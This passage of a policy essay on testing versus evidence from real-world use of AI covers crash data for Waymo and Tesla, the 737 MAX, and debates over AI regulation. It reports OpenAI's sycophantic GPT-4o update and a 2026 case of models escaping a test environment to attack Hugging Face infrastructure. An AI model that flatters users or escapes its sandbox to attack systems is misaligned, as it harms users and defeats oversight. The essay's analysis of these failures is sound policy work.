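where N is the amount of use, f the failure rate, d the chance that someone notices a failure and r the chance that they report it. A regulator sees only R. Ten reports could mean 1,000 uses of a bad system whose failures everybody reports, or a million uses of a good one, or a million uses of a bad one whose failures hardly anyone notices.

In medicine, d seems to be low. ECRI surveyed 124 American hospital leaders responsible for quality and safety. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed to be wrong or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure, which is perhaps the most telling answer given their responsibilities. Mandatory reports also have no category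 for problems such as a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients, although they have categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

Car crashes are much easier to notice. In 2021 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026), a road safety institute funded by insurers, called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, an NHTSA presentation of the data, states that "no safety claims are being made" (Espeland,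 2026).

Even counting the crashes takes work. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with every report about automated driving systems and removed those that did not belong.

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All reports that companies filed | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Automation confirmed as switched on | 3,253 |
| Public roads only | 3,031 |
| One record per crash | 2,668 |
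| After reading the descriptions | 2,450 |

Anyone who simply counted the reports would therefore overstate the number of relevant crashes by more than half.

Companies also fill in the form differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered "Remote". A researcher who searches the years 2021 to 2024 for "None" finds 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, but misses another 120 listed with remote operators. The researcher might then conclude that almost no other company had driverless crashes.

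The record of whether a vehicle was towed can also mislead, though it looks objective. The reports list 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators often tow a robotaxi because it can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. When any tow was treated as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

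The companies write the descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the structured fields of the same reports. In 7.5% of injury crashes, the description did not mention the injury and the model judged that nobody would have called the police. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text alone. This could happen without the companies writing anything false, if a description dwells on the other driver's behaviour.

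### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Researchers need the distance driven to turn a crash count into a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, along with 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. These counts don't show that Waymo is the most dangerous of the three, because they don't account for mileage. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox.

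Waymo's growth shows how a crash count can mislead when it isn't adjusted for distance driven. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. Six months later it was 271.3 million. In those six months the cars covered twice the distance that IIHS studied over four years, so at the same crash rate they would have had twice as many crashes.

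*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 groups. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, based the human benchmarks on police-reported crashes and state mileage data. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes were also significantly rarer.

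*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a more independent study from the IIHS, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. That is 1.3 per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. If Waymo shifted its fleet from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall advantage would shrink even if the software stayed the same.

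The figures for human drivers also need care, because drivers don't report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues tried to exclude Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported, and judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes in the companies' reports were comparable. Jang applied a similar standard to the same set and kept about 27%. If the difference applied equally to Waymo's driverless crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 1.24 times as high, and its advantage would fall from 68% to 60%. Reasonable disagreement about what counts as a crash can therefore change the result by eight percentage points, but Waymo's rate would still be well below that of human drivers.

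Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. These figures are probably higher than IIHS's because they cover liability claims, which people make against the party they think was at fault, and Waymo's cars are usually the ones that get hit. In Jang's more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one. (If driverless cars brake more abruptly, they may provoke some of the crashes in which they are hit, so this ratio alone could flatter them.)

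Serious injuries are rarer, so there is less evidence about them. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 35 crashes. That implies about 38 expected crashes and three actual ones. With a count this low, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 77% to 98%, allowing only for chance. For deaths, RAND's estimate of 275 million miles still applies.

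About 52% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data happened with no passenger on board, which lowers the injury rate. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only crashes with a passenger are counted, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the gap. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but this part of the reduction does not measure how well the software drives.

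Empty miles also affect the comparison because a robotaxi drives some distance with nobody aboard to reach its next customer, while a human driver's car always carries at least one person. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its total crashes divided by its miles with a passenger would be 0.32 ÷ 0.5 = 64% of the human rate, an advantage of 36% instead of 68%. The true share of empty miles may be different. A passenger judging the risk of a ride should use the rate per mile driven, but a city estimating the effect of replacing private cars with robotaxis should also consider the empty miles.

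*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats all this as an example of a general mistake, which is using data collected for monitoring or compliance to rank AI systems. The recorded events may not reflect the ability in question, the data may omit how much each system was used, and the systems may have worked in different conditions. The operator may also decide what gets recorded. California's reports of how often human test drivers took over from automated cars had several of these faults. For example, a company could improve its figure by testing on easier roads.

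Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator first states the claim, then sets out which outcome, exposure, conditions and comparison would support it. The proposal is conceptual and they have not tried it on a real system, but it fits the driving studies well. Jang compared only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so the study could include every company. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. A company whose cars crashed twice as often as human drivers could show the same mix, so this finding can't replace a crash rate.

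Their most practical advice is to decide before release which exposure data to record, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. This may also be the hardest advice to enforce, because the company that runs a system has both the best data and the strongest interest in the result. IIHS could calculate a rate only because Waymo chose to publish its mileage. Relying on Waymo's figures does little harm to the main finding, since Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to show a 68% advantage if none existed. An advantage of 10% would deserve much less trust, because a much smaller overstatement could produce it.

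### What AI companies publish from their logs

Conversation logs are the closest available record of how people use general-purpose models. OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT sorted about 1.1 million conversations by topic and found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Anthropic's Economic Index, published since February 2025, matches conversations with its model Claude to tasks in a US government database of occupations. Such data can reveal uses that no provider has declared.

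Conversations are often private, so the companies try to analyse them without staff reading them. Anthropic described its method, Clio, in December 2024. One model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that contain too few people, and another model checks the rest for private information. Analysts see that many people asked for help with a certain kind of task, but not who they were or what they wrote. OpenAI's researchers also used software to classify the messages and did not read them.

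Setting a minimum group size protects users quite well but hides rare uses. If analysts can see only groups of at least 1,000 people, 40 employers using the model to reject job applicants will not appear, or will be merged into a larger group such as "help with documents". A company can lower the threshold for its own safety staff, who may need to find a handful of dangerous users, but then it can't publish what they see.

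Outsiders can't check whether the software sorted the conversations correctly, because they don't have the conversations, and they can't see what the company chose not to publish. OpenAI's study covered consumer accounts and left out deleted chats, people who said they were under 18, and people who had refused to let the company train on their messages. It would therefore miss a recruiter's use of ChatGPT on a business plan, along with most of the other professional uses that the EU counts as high-risk.

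Sorting errors matter most for rare events. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users a week, that is 1.2 million people. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false positives, a third of that number. Schwartz and Waters describe a cruder version of this problem, in which a filter that searches for words such as "self-harm" cannot distinguish a public health campaign from a person in crisis. OpenAI warned that conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent are hard to detect and measure, but an uncertain estimate is more useful than none, and few of its competitors had published anything comparable at the time.

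A log also ends with the conversation, so it can show that someone asked about chest pain and got good advice, but not whether they went to hospital. More use isn't necessarily a sign of success, either. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which employees with generative AI took on more tasks and found their work more intense and fragmented, though they would probably appear satisfied in the provider's log.

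WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Anyone can check how well a classifier sorts these conversations. But people who know that strangers will read their messages are unlikely to paste in a patient's file or a stack of job applications.

### How long drift takes to show

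Even careful monitoring can take a long time to reveal drift. Suppose that a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50% because the hospital has changed its laboratory equipment. To detect the fall with 80% probability by comparing two periods of equal length, the hospital needs about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

septic patients in each. MetroHealth had about 150 a month, so the fall would take some two and a half months to show up. In that time the model would miss about 38 patients whom it would have caught before. A small hospital might need years, unless it could pool its data with others.

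Someone also has to establish which patients were septic. Bayesian Health's clearance includes a plan to monitor the system's performance and report it to users, but in the study for the FDA, doctors had to review every record that a computer couldn't rule out. A hospital can more easily watch for other signs, such as a sudden change in the number of alerts or in how often a laboratory value is missing. Staff can notice such a change within days, but they can't tell from it whether the model has become less accurate. When the correct diagnosis takes time to emerge, as with interval cancers in breast screening, a direct check of accuracy has to wait while the software keeps reading scans.

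## Evidence from accident and incident investigations

A hospital can learn from a count of missed patients that its sepsis model has become worse, but to find out why, someone has to trace particular failures back to what the system did, what its users saw, and what its designers had expected those users to do. Air accident investigators do this routinely by comparing recordings from the aircraft with the manufacturer's certification documents and looking for where the two diverge.

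Refuting an assumption in a safety assessment takes far fewer cases than estimating an accident rate. If the assessment relies on pilots always reacting at once to a certain failure, one trained crew that doesn't disproves the assumption. Two crashes soon after a new airliner enters service may show that its accident rate is high, but engineers can't learn from the rate what to change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

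Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

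*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS activating by mistake. According to the report, Boeing simulated this for pilots by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a cause.

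In real flight, a faulty sensor that triggers MCAS also triggers warnings. The captain's control column shakes to warn of a stall, and messages appear because the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these warnings.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column and would follow a memorised procedure that included cutting off the electric trim. The word "immediate" came from a passage in FAA guidance that does not specify a number of seconds. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models.

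On this basis Boeing rated a mistaken activation as "major". The European ranges described earlier allow a major failure to be up to 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one, so the assumption about pilots mattered a great deal. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots evaluate it in a simulator again, and kept the rating.

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other throughout the flight. The captain's column started shaking as the aircraft took off. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died.

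On 10 March 2019 a similar sensor failure led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people and brought the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. But the nose was already trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact they seem to have turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

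The most revealing flight may be the one before the first crash, when a different Lion Air crew landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault. The system activated several times before the captain used the cutout switches. He then turned the trim back on, saw the problem return, and cut it off again. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. The earlier flight would have counted as a success in accident statistics. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel warnings, which sound like an instrument problem.

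Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the existing procedure and leave the trim cut off. This still relied on pilots to recognise the failure among the alarms, and the second crash came four months later. Boeing then had to change the aircraft, and in November 2020 the FAA approved the design modifications and new pilot training that let US airlines fly the MAX again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

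AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt's statement that the pilots in both accidents had responded differently from what Boeing and the FAA expected. The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its assessment of the MAX, taking into account all the alerts pilots might face at once, and to require the same for other airliners whose makers had assumed pilots would respond immediately. It also asked for proper methods of testing such assumptions and for cockpit systems that help pilots see what to do first.

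The problem was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry concluded that manufacturers needed better ways to validate how people respond to failures. After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, French investigators found that a series of messages had failed to help the crew work out what was wrong. Lawmakers passed a law only after two more crashes.

According to the NTSB, Congress directed the FAA in December 2020 to implement the recommendations, which it cited by number. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, a manufacturer seeking approval for an airliner will have to show that its assumptions about response times are realistic. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method, and reflect what human-factors experts generally accept. This requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues certain further regulations.

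Other parts of the law have firmer dates. Since 27 December 2022, it has barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the aircraft's alerts help the crew decide what to do first, though it exempts aircraft whose makers applied before the law passed. The timetable for adding required safety features to the 737 MAX starts when the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest MAX. Three years later, nobody may fly a MAX without them. The FAA's 2024 rule on safety assessments, described earlier, and the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) also date from the period of reform after the crashes.

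Working out a realistic response time is harder than requiring one. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed the research for the FAA and interviewed ten of its staff. They concluded that more specific findings, such as how many seconds pilots take to respond in a given situation, apply less well to other situations. They say more research is needed on assessing manufacturers' assumptions about response times, and suggest exploring whether anonymised data on pilots' performance could be collected after a design is approved. If they are right, regulators cannot write one correct number of seconds into a rule, and each manufacturer would have to test the particular failure, with all its alarms, on pilots who resemble those who will fly the aircraft.

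### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver is supposed to supervise at all times and take over when necessary. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla did not have to submit a study of driver behaviour for approval before selling Autopilot. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 NHTSA was still asking how the company had used behavioural science in the design, which jobs involved evaluating human behaviour, and whether those jobs still existed. Tesla's assumptions about drivers are easier to establish, because in its December 2023 recall report it described the driver as the vehicle's operator, with hands on the wheel at all times and ready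 to intervene.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results.

| What the review found | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 |
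| The car was using a beta version of Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system | 75 |
| The other vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| The cause was indeterminate | 131 |
| The crash was unrelated, or Autopilot was not fully in use | 81 |
| Other | 37 |

The investigation's conclusions concern the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The first row includes 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had good enough recordings to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of these, the driver could have seen it for at least five seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than 150 metres. Investigators could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

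The drivers had passed Tesla's own checks that they were engaged, even though they apparently weren't watching the road. This is damaging evidence about checks meant to keep drivers attentive. The data don't show how often Autopilot users stop watching, because they leave out anyone who looked up in time to avoid a crash. Drivers without Autopilot also look at their phones and hit things in plain view.

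NHTSA's case against Autopilot's design depended partly on a comparison with other manufacturers' systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist". NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

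NHTSA reached this conclusion without a reliable crash rate. Tesla's cars automatically send it crash data, but mostly when an airbag or similar device is set off, and only if the car has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. Airbags inflate in just 18% of crashes that American police record, so if Autopilot crashes are typical, Tesla's automatic data would miss most of them. Most competitors, however, rely on customers to report crashes, so Tesla's count could look high simply because it learns of more of them. NHTSA said that this did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and its competitors, and relied on the circumstances of the crashes instead of comparing totals.

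On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car with Autopilot that it had built for the American market. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks, and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla wrote that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation, but in the same report it accepted that in certain circumstances its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

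NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another into the remedy the same day. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes after the update and concerns from NHTSA's preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Twenty crashes in four and a half months is between four and five a month. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. But the 20 were only the crashes that the agency had identified so far, the cars had received the update at different times, and nobody has published how far they drove with Autopilot on. The lower monthly figure therefore does not establish that the update prevented most such crashes.

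NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8%, had the remedy by the end of 2025. That completion rate is excellent for a recall, but it only measures installation. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about whether drivers now pay more attention. There is similar doubt about the recall Waymo filed in December 2025 over driverless cars that passed stopped school buses. NHTSA opened a query into that recall as well on 6 November 2026.

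Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing before the question of the remedy was settled. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had ruled in December 2025 that the name was misleading, and its *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports the change. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* adds that the company has dropped the steering feature from new cars, though millions of existing cars still have it.

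### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed most of its tests. The model did well on stored tests of abilities such as maths and coding, and generally did well on tests of its behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one by giving it to a small number of users (an A/B test), and they seemed to like it.

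Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not test for it. OpenAI had to choose between favorable measurements and a vague complaint, and it released the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

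The mistaken assumption about users was that an answer people like is good for them. In this update, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied on ratings and preferences, along with usage patterns. If users had rewarded flattery in training, they would probably reward it in the test too, so the test was poorly suited to catching the problem.

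A small test would also miss rare but serious effects. Suppose that the update pushed one user in 10,000 into a dangerous decision. In a test with 5,000 users, the chance of seeing no such case is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61,

but among 500 million users there would be 50,000. (These rates are invented, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people the update harmed.)

This case shows that evidence from use does not always correct the errors of tests. The A/B test was evidence from use, but its result was misleading, and a few experts who talked to the model came closest to the truth. Still, wider use exposed the problem. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

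OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. Simon Willison, a software developer who had found the company's first statement thin, compared the longer account to a good report on a system outage (Willison, 2025). The account is unusually frank, but OpenAI chose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot check how many testers objected or how strongly.

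### What hindsight does to a warning

Once investigators know how a story ends, the warning that mattered stands out from the rest. The testers' unease looks decisive now, but whether OpenAI should have acted on it depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose that one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and that testers say something feels off about 80% of the flawed ones and 30% of the good ones. The chance that an update is flawed when testers complain is then

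(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.12.

A company that blocked every such update would hold back about seven good ones for each bad one. That may still be justified if a delay does little harm, and testers could use the time to find out what is bothering them. The real percentages are unknown, and OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its account, far too few to estimate them.

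Investigators look into systems that have already failed, so equally bad assumptions stay hidden in systems that have avoided failure by luck. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots for its other models, and the two MAX crashes don't show how often pilots have coped with failures in those models. Calculating the risk to a MAX passenger also requires the number of flights, not just the 346 deaths. Investigations are best at finding assumptions that need testing, and user studies or monitoring with good exposure data can then measure how often those assumptions fail.

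### Who investigates

In aviation, the investigator is separate from the manufacturer and the regulator. The NTSB told a Senate committee that it is "not a regulatory agency" and does not certify organisations, individuals or equipment (NTSB). Under international rules, Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the crashes on their territory, and the NTSB took part because the aircraft was American. This separation mattered because the FAA's own guidance was part of the problem. It allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly, without telling manufacturers how to account for several alarms sounding at once. A regulator investigating alone might have blamed Boeing or the pilots and left its guidance unchanged.

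The NTSB is independent but can only recommend changes, and in this case Congress had to pass a law to make them mandatory. NHTSA both investigates defects in cars and regulates the companies that make them. It can press for a recall directly, but it has less reason to ask whether its own rules allowed a weak design onto the road. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated vehicles, told reporters that the agency's later questions to Tesla were a response to criticism from legislators (Fortune).

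When a chatbot fails, the company behind it usually investigates itself. This can be quick, as when OpenAI published its longer account a week after completing the release, while the NTSB's recommendations came almost eleven months after the first MAX crash. But a company has little incentive to publish findings that would help someone sue it. The AI laws described earlier require incident reports, but none creates an equivalent of the NTSB, which can investigate AI in an aircraft or a car but not in a recruitment tool.

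The EU's AI Act comes closest to protecting the evidence. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate a serious incident and cooperate with the authorities. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article does not apply yet.

AI investigators would have an advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot repeat a flight such as Lion Air 610. A company that has kept the exact version of a model, its instructions and the user's messages can rerun the conversation a thousand times to see how often it goes wrong. All of this must be kept until somebody suspects a problem, and the six months for which the Act requires deployers to keep logs could be too short if, for example, a missed tumour is discovered after a year.

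## Arguments over whether AI rules should require both

Legally requiring companies to keep records of their systems for several years would cost money and mean storing more private data. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much regulators should rely on evidence from use. Some people would regulate how AI is used, some what models can do, and some the companies that build them. Others would require evidence from both tests and use, in proportion to the risk.

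### Regulating use

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that governments have traditionally regulated what people do with a technology rather than how engineers build it. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how to make hammers. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal with or without AI, so Perault would train prosecutors to enforce existing laws. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose start-ups would bear some of the cost of rules on development.

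In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare careful drivers taking big Ford pickup trucks down a narrow street at 10 mph with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 mph. The Fiats are more dangerous, though the trucks are more powerful. Similarly, a small model in a sensitive job can do more damage than a large one that never leaves the laboratory. Frazier and Reddie would check whether a model's training data suit its intended use. A model trained on North American hospital records, for example, may do badly in rural African clinics.

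Stoica gives the fullest account of what evidence should replace tests as the centre of regulation. Society checks that drivers and doctors have basic qualifications, then holds them responsible for what they do. Stoica wants AI systems to be treated similarly, with tests as a baseline and continuous, independent assessment in real use. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly would get some legal protection. Besides Arena, Stoica chairs Databricks and Anyscale, which sell software for building and running AI, and so has an interest in light rules on development as well as in evaluation after release.

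These arguments work best for harms that the victim can notice and trace. Someone hit with a hammer knows they were harmed, but a job applicant whom a chatbot unfairly ranks near the bottom will probably never find out, let alone sue. The comparison with cars also leaves out that both the trucks and the Fiats had to meet safety standards before anyone could buy them. A widely used model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of hospitals, whereas a bad doctor harms only their own patients.

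A system can also do harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined the attack, and OpenAI had not intended to release the model mainly responsible. OpenAI could not have learned of the danger from that model by monitoring customers' use.

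### Regulating capability

Jérémie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which people might use in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow. He called regulating such a model use by use a "losing game of whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Gladstone AI advises governments on AI risk, so it stands to gain if governments take these risks seriously.

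The case is even stronger for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model or see what they do with it. Tesla could send a software update to nearly every car it recalled, but the developer of a published model can only offer a safer version, and anyone who prefers the dangerous one can keep it. Evidence from use may therefore come too late for anyone to act on, which makes testing before release much more important.

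Some harms are also too severe for governments to rely on learning from failures. Flying became safer partly because investigators studied crashes, but no government would want to wait for several engineered pandemics to learn how to prevent them.

Cullen O'Keefe makes a more limited claim in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that safety is not a model property. O'Keefe thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. That seems right, because removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model makes every product built on it safer, but changing a model can't ensure that a nurse reads an alert.

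Critics say that rules on models hold back useful applications, scientific work and competition while preventing little harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of their points compelling, though it doesn't try to settle the debate. The question is difficult partly because the same ability can be used for good or harm. A model skilled at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and those who exploit them, and regulators can't tell from a test of that skill which group will use it more.

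Regulators also need a way to decide which models are capable enough to cover. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to replace fixed computing-power thresholds with a definition based on the relevant capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would develop and update the definition. Capabilities would be a better basis for the rules than computing power, but the tests would have to be reliable enough to decide legal duties, and companies would know which results to avoid. Even a perfect definition also would not help a hospital find out whether its triage tool works.

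### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan point to risks that neither tests of a model nor data from its users would reveal. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are fairly harmless separately. They contrast medicines with banking. A manufacturer usually can't make a drug more dangerous after shipping it, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI is more like banking in this respect, because the company usually continues to run and change the system.

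A rule about companies also avoids having to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine their models. Large developers could instead report any dangerous capabilities they find at regular intervals, and whenever they make a major decision in between. LawAI recommends a similar approach to incident reports in California. The state's law covers only models above its compute threshold, and the public doesn't know whether the model behind the Hugging Face breach was above it. LawAI would have frontier developers report serious incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

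Ball was a think-tank researcher at the time and then joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They present the proposal as exploratory and consider two objections. The first is that a company might split itself up so that each part spends less than the $1 billion annual threshold. They reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

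Rules that cover only the largest developers leave out narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims. Most makers of medical AI will never spend anything like $1 billion a year on research, so these rules would produce no evidence about their products. Such rules could supplement usage-based and capability-based assessment, but could not replace either for most of the high-risk systems that hospitals, banks and employers use.

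### Requiring both, scaled to risk

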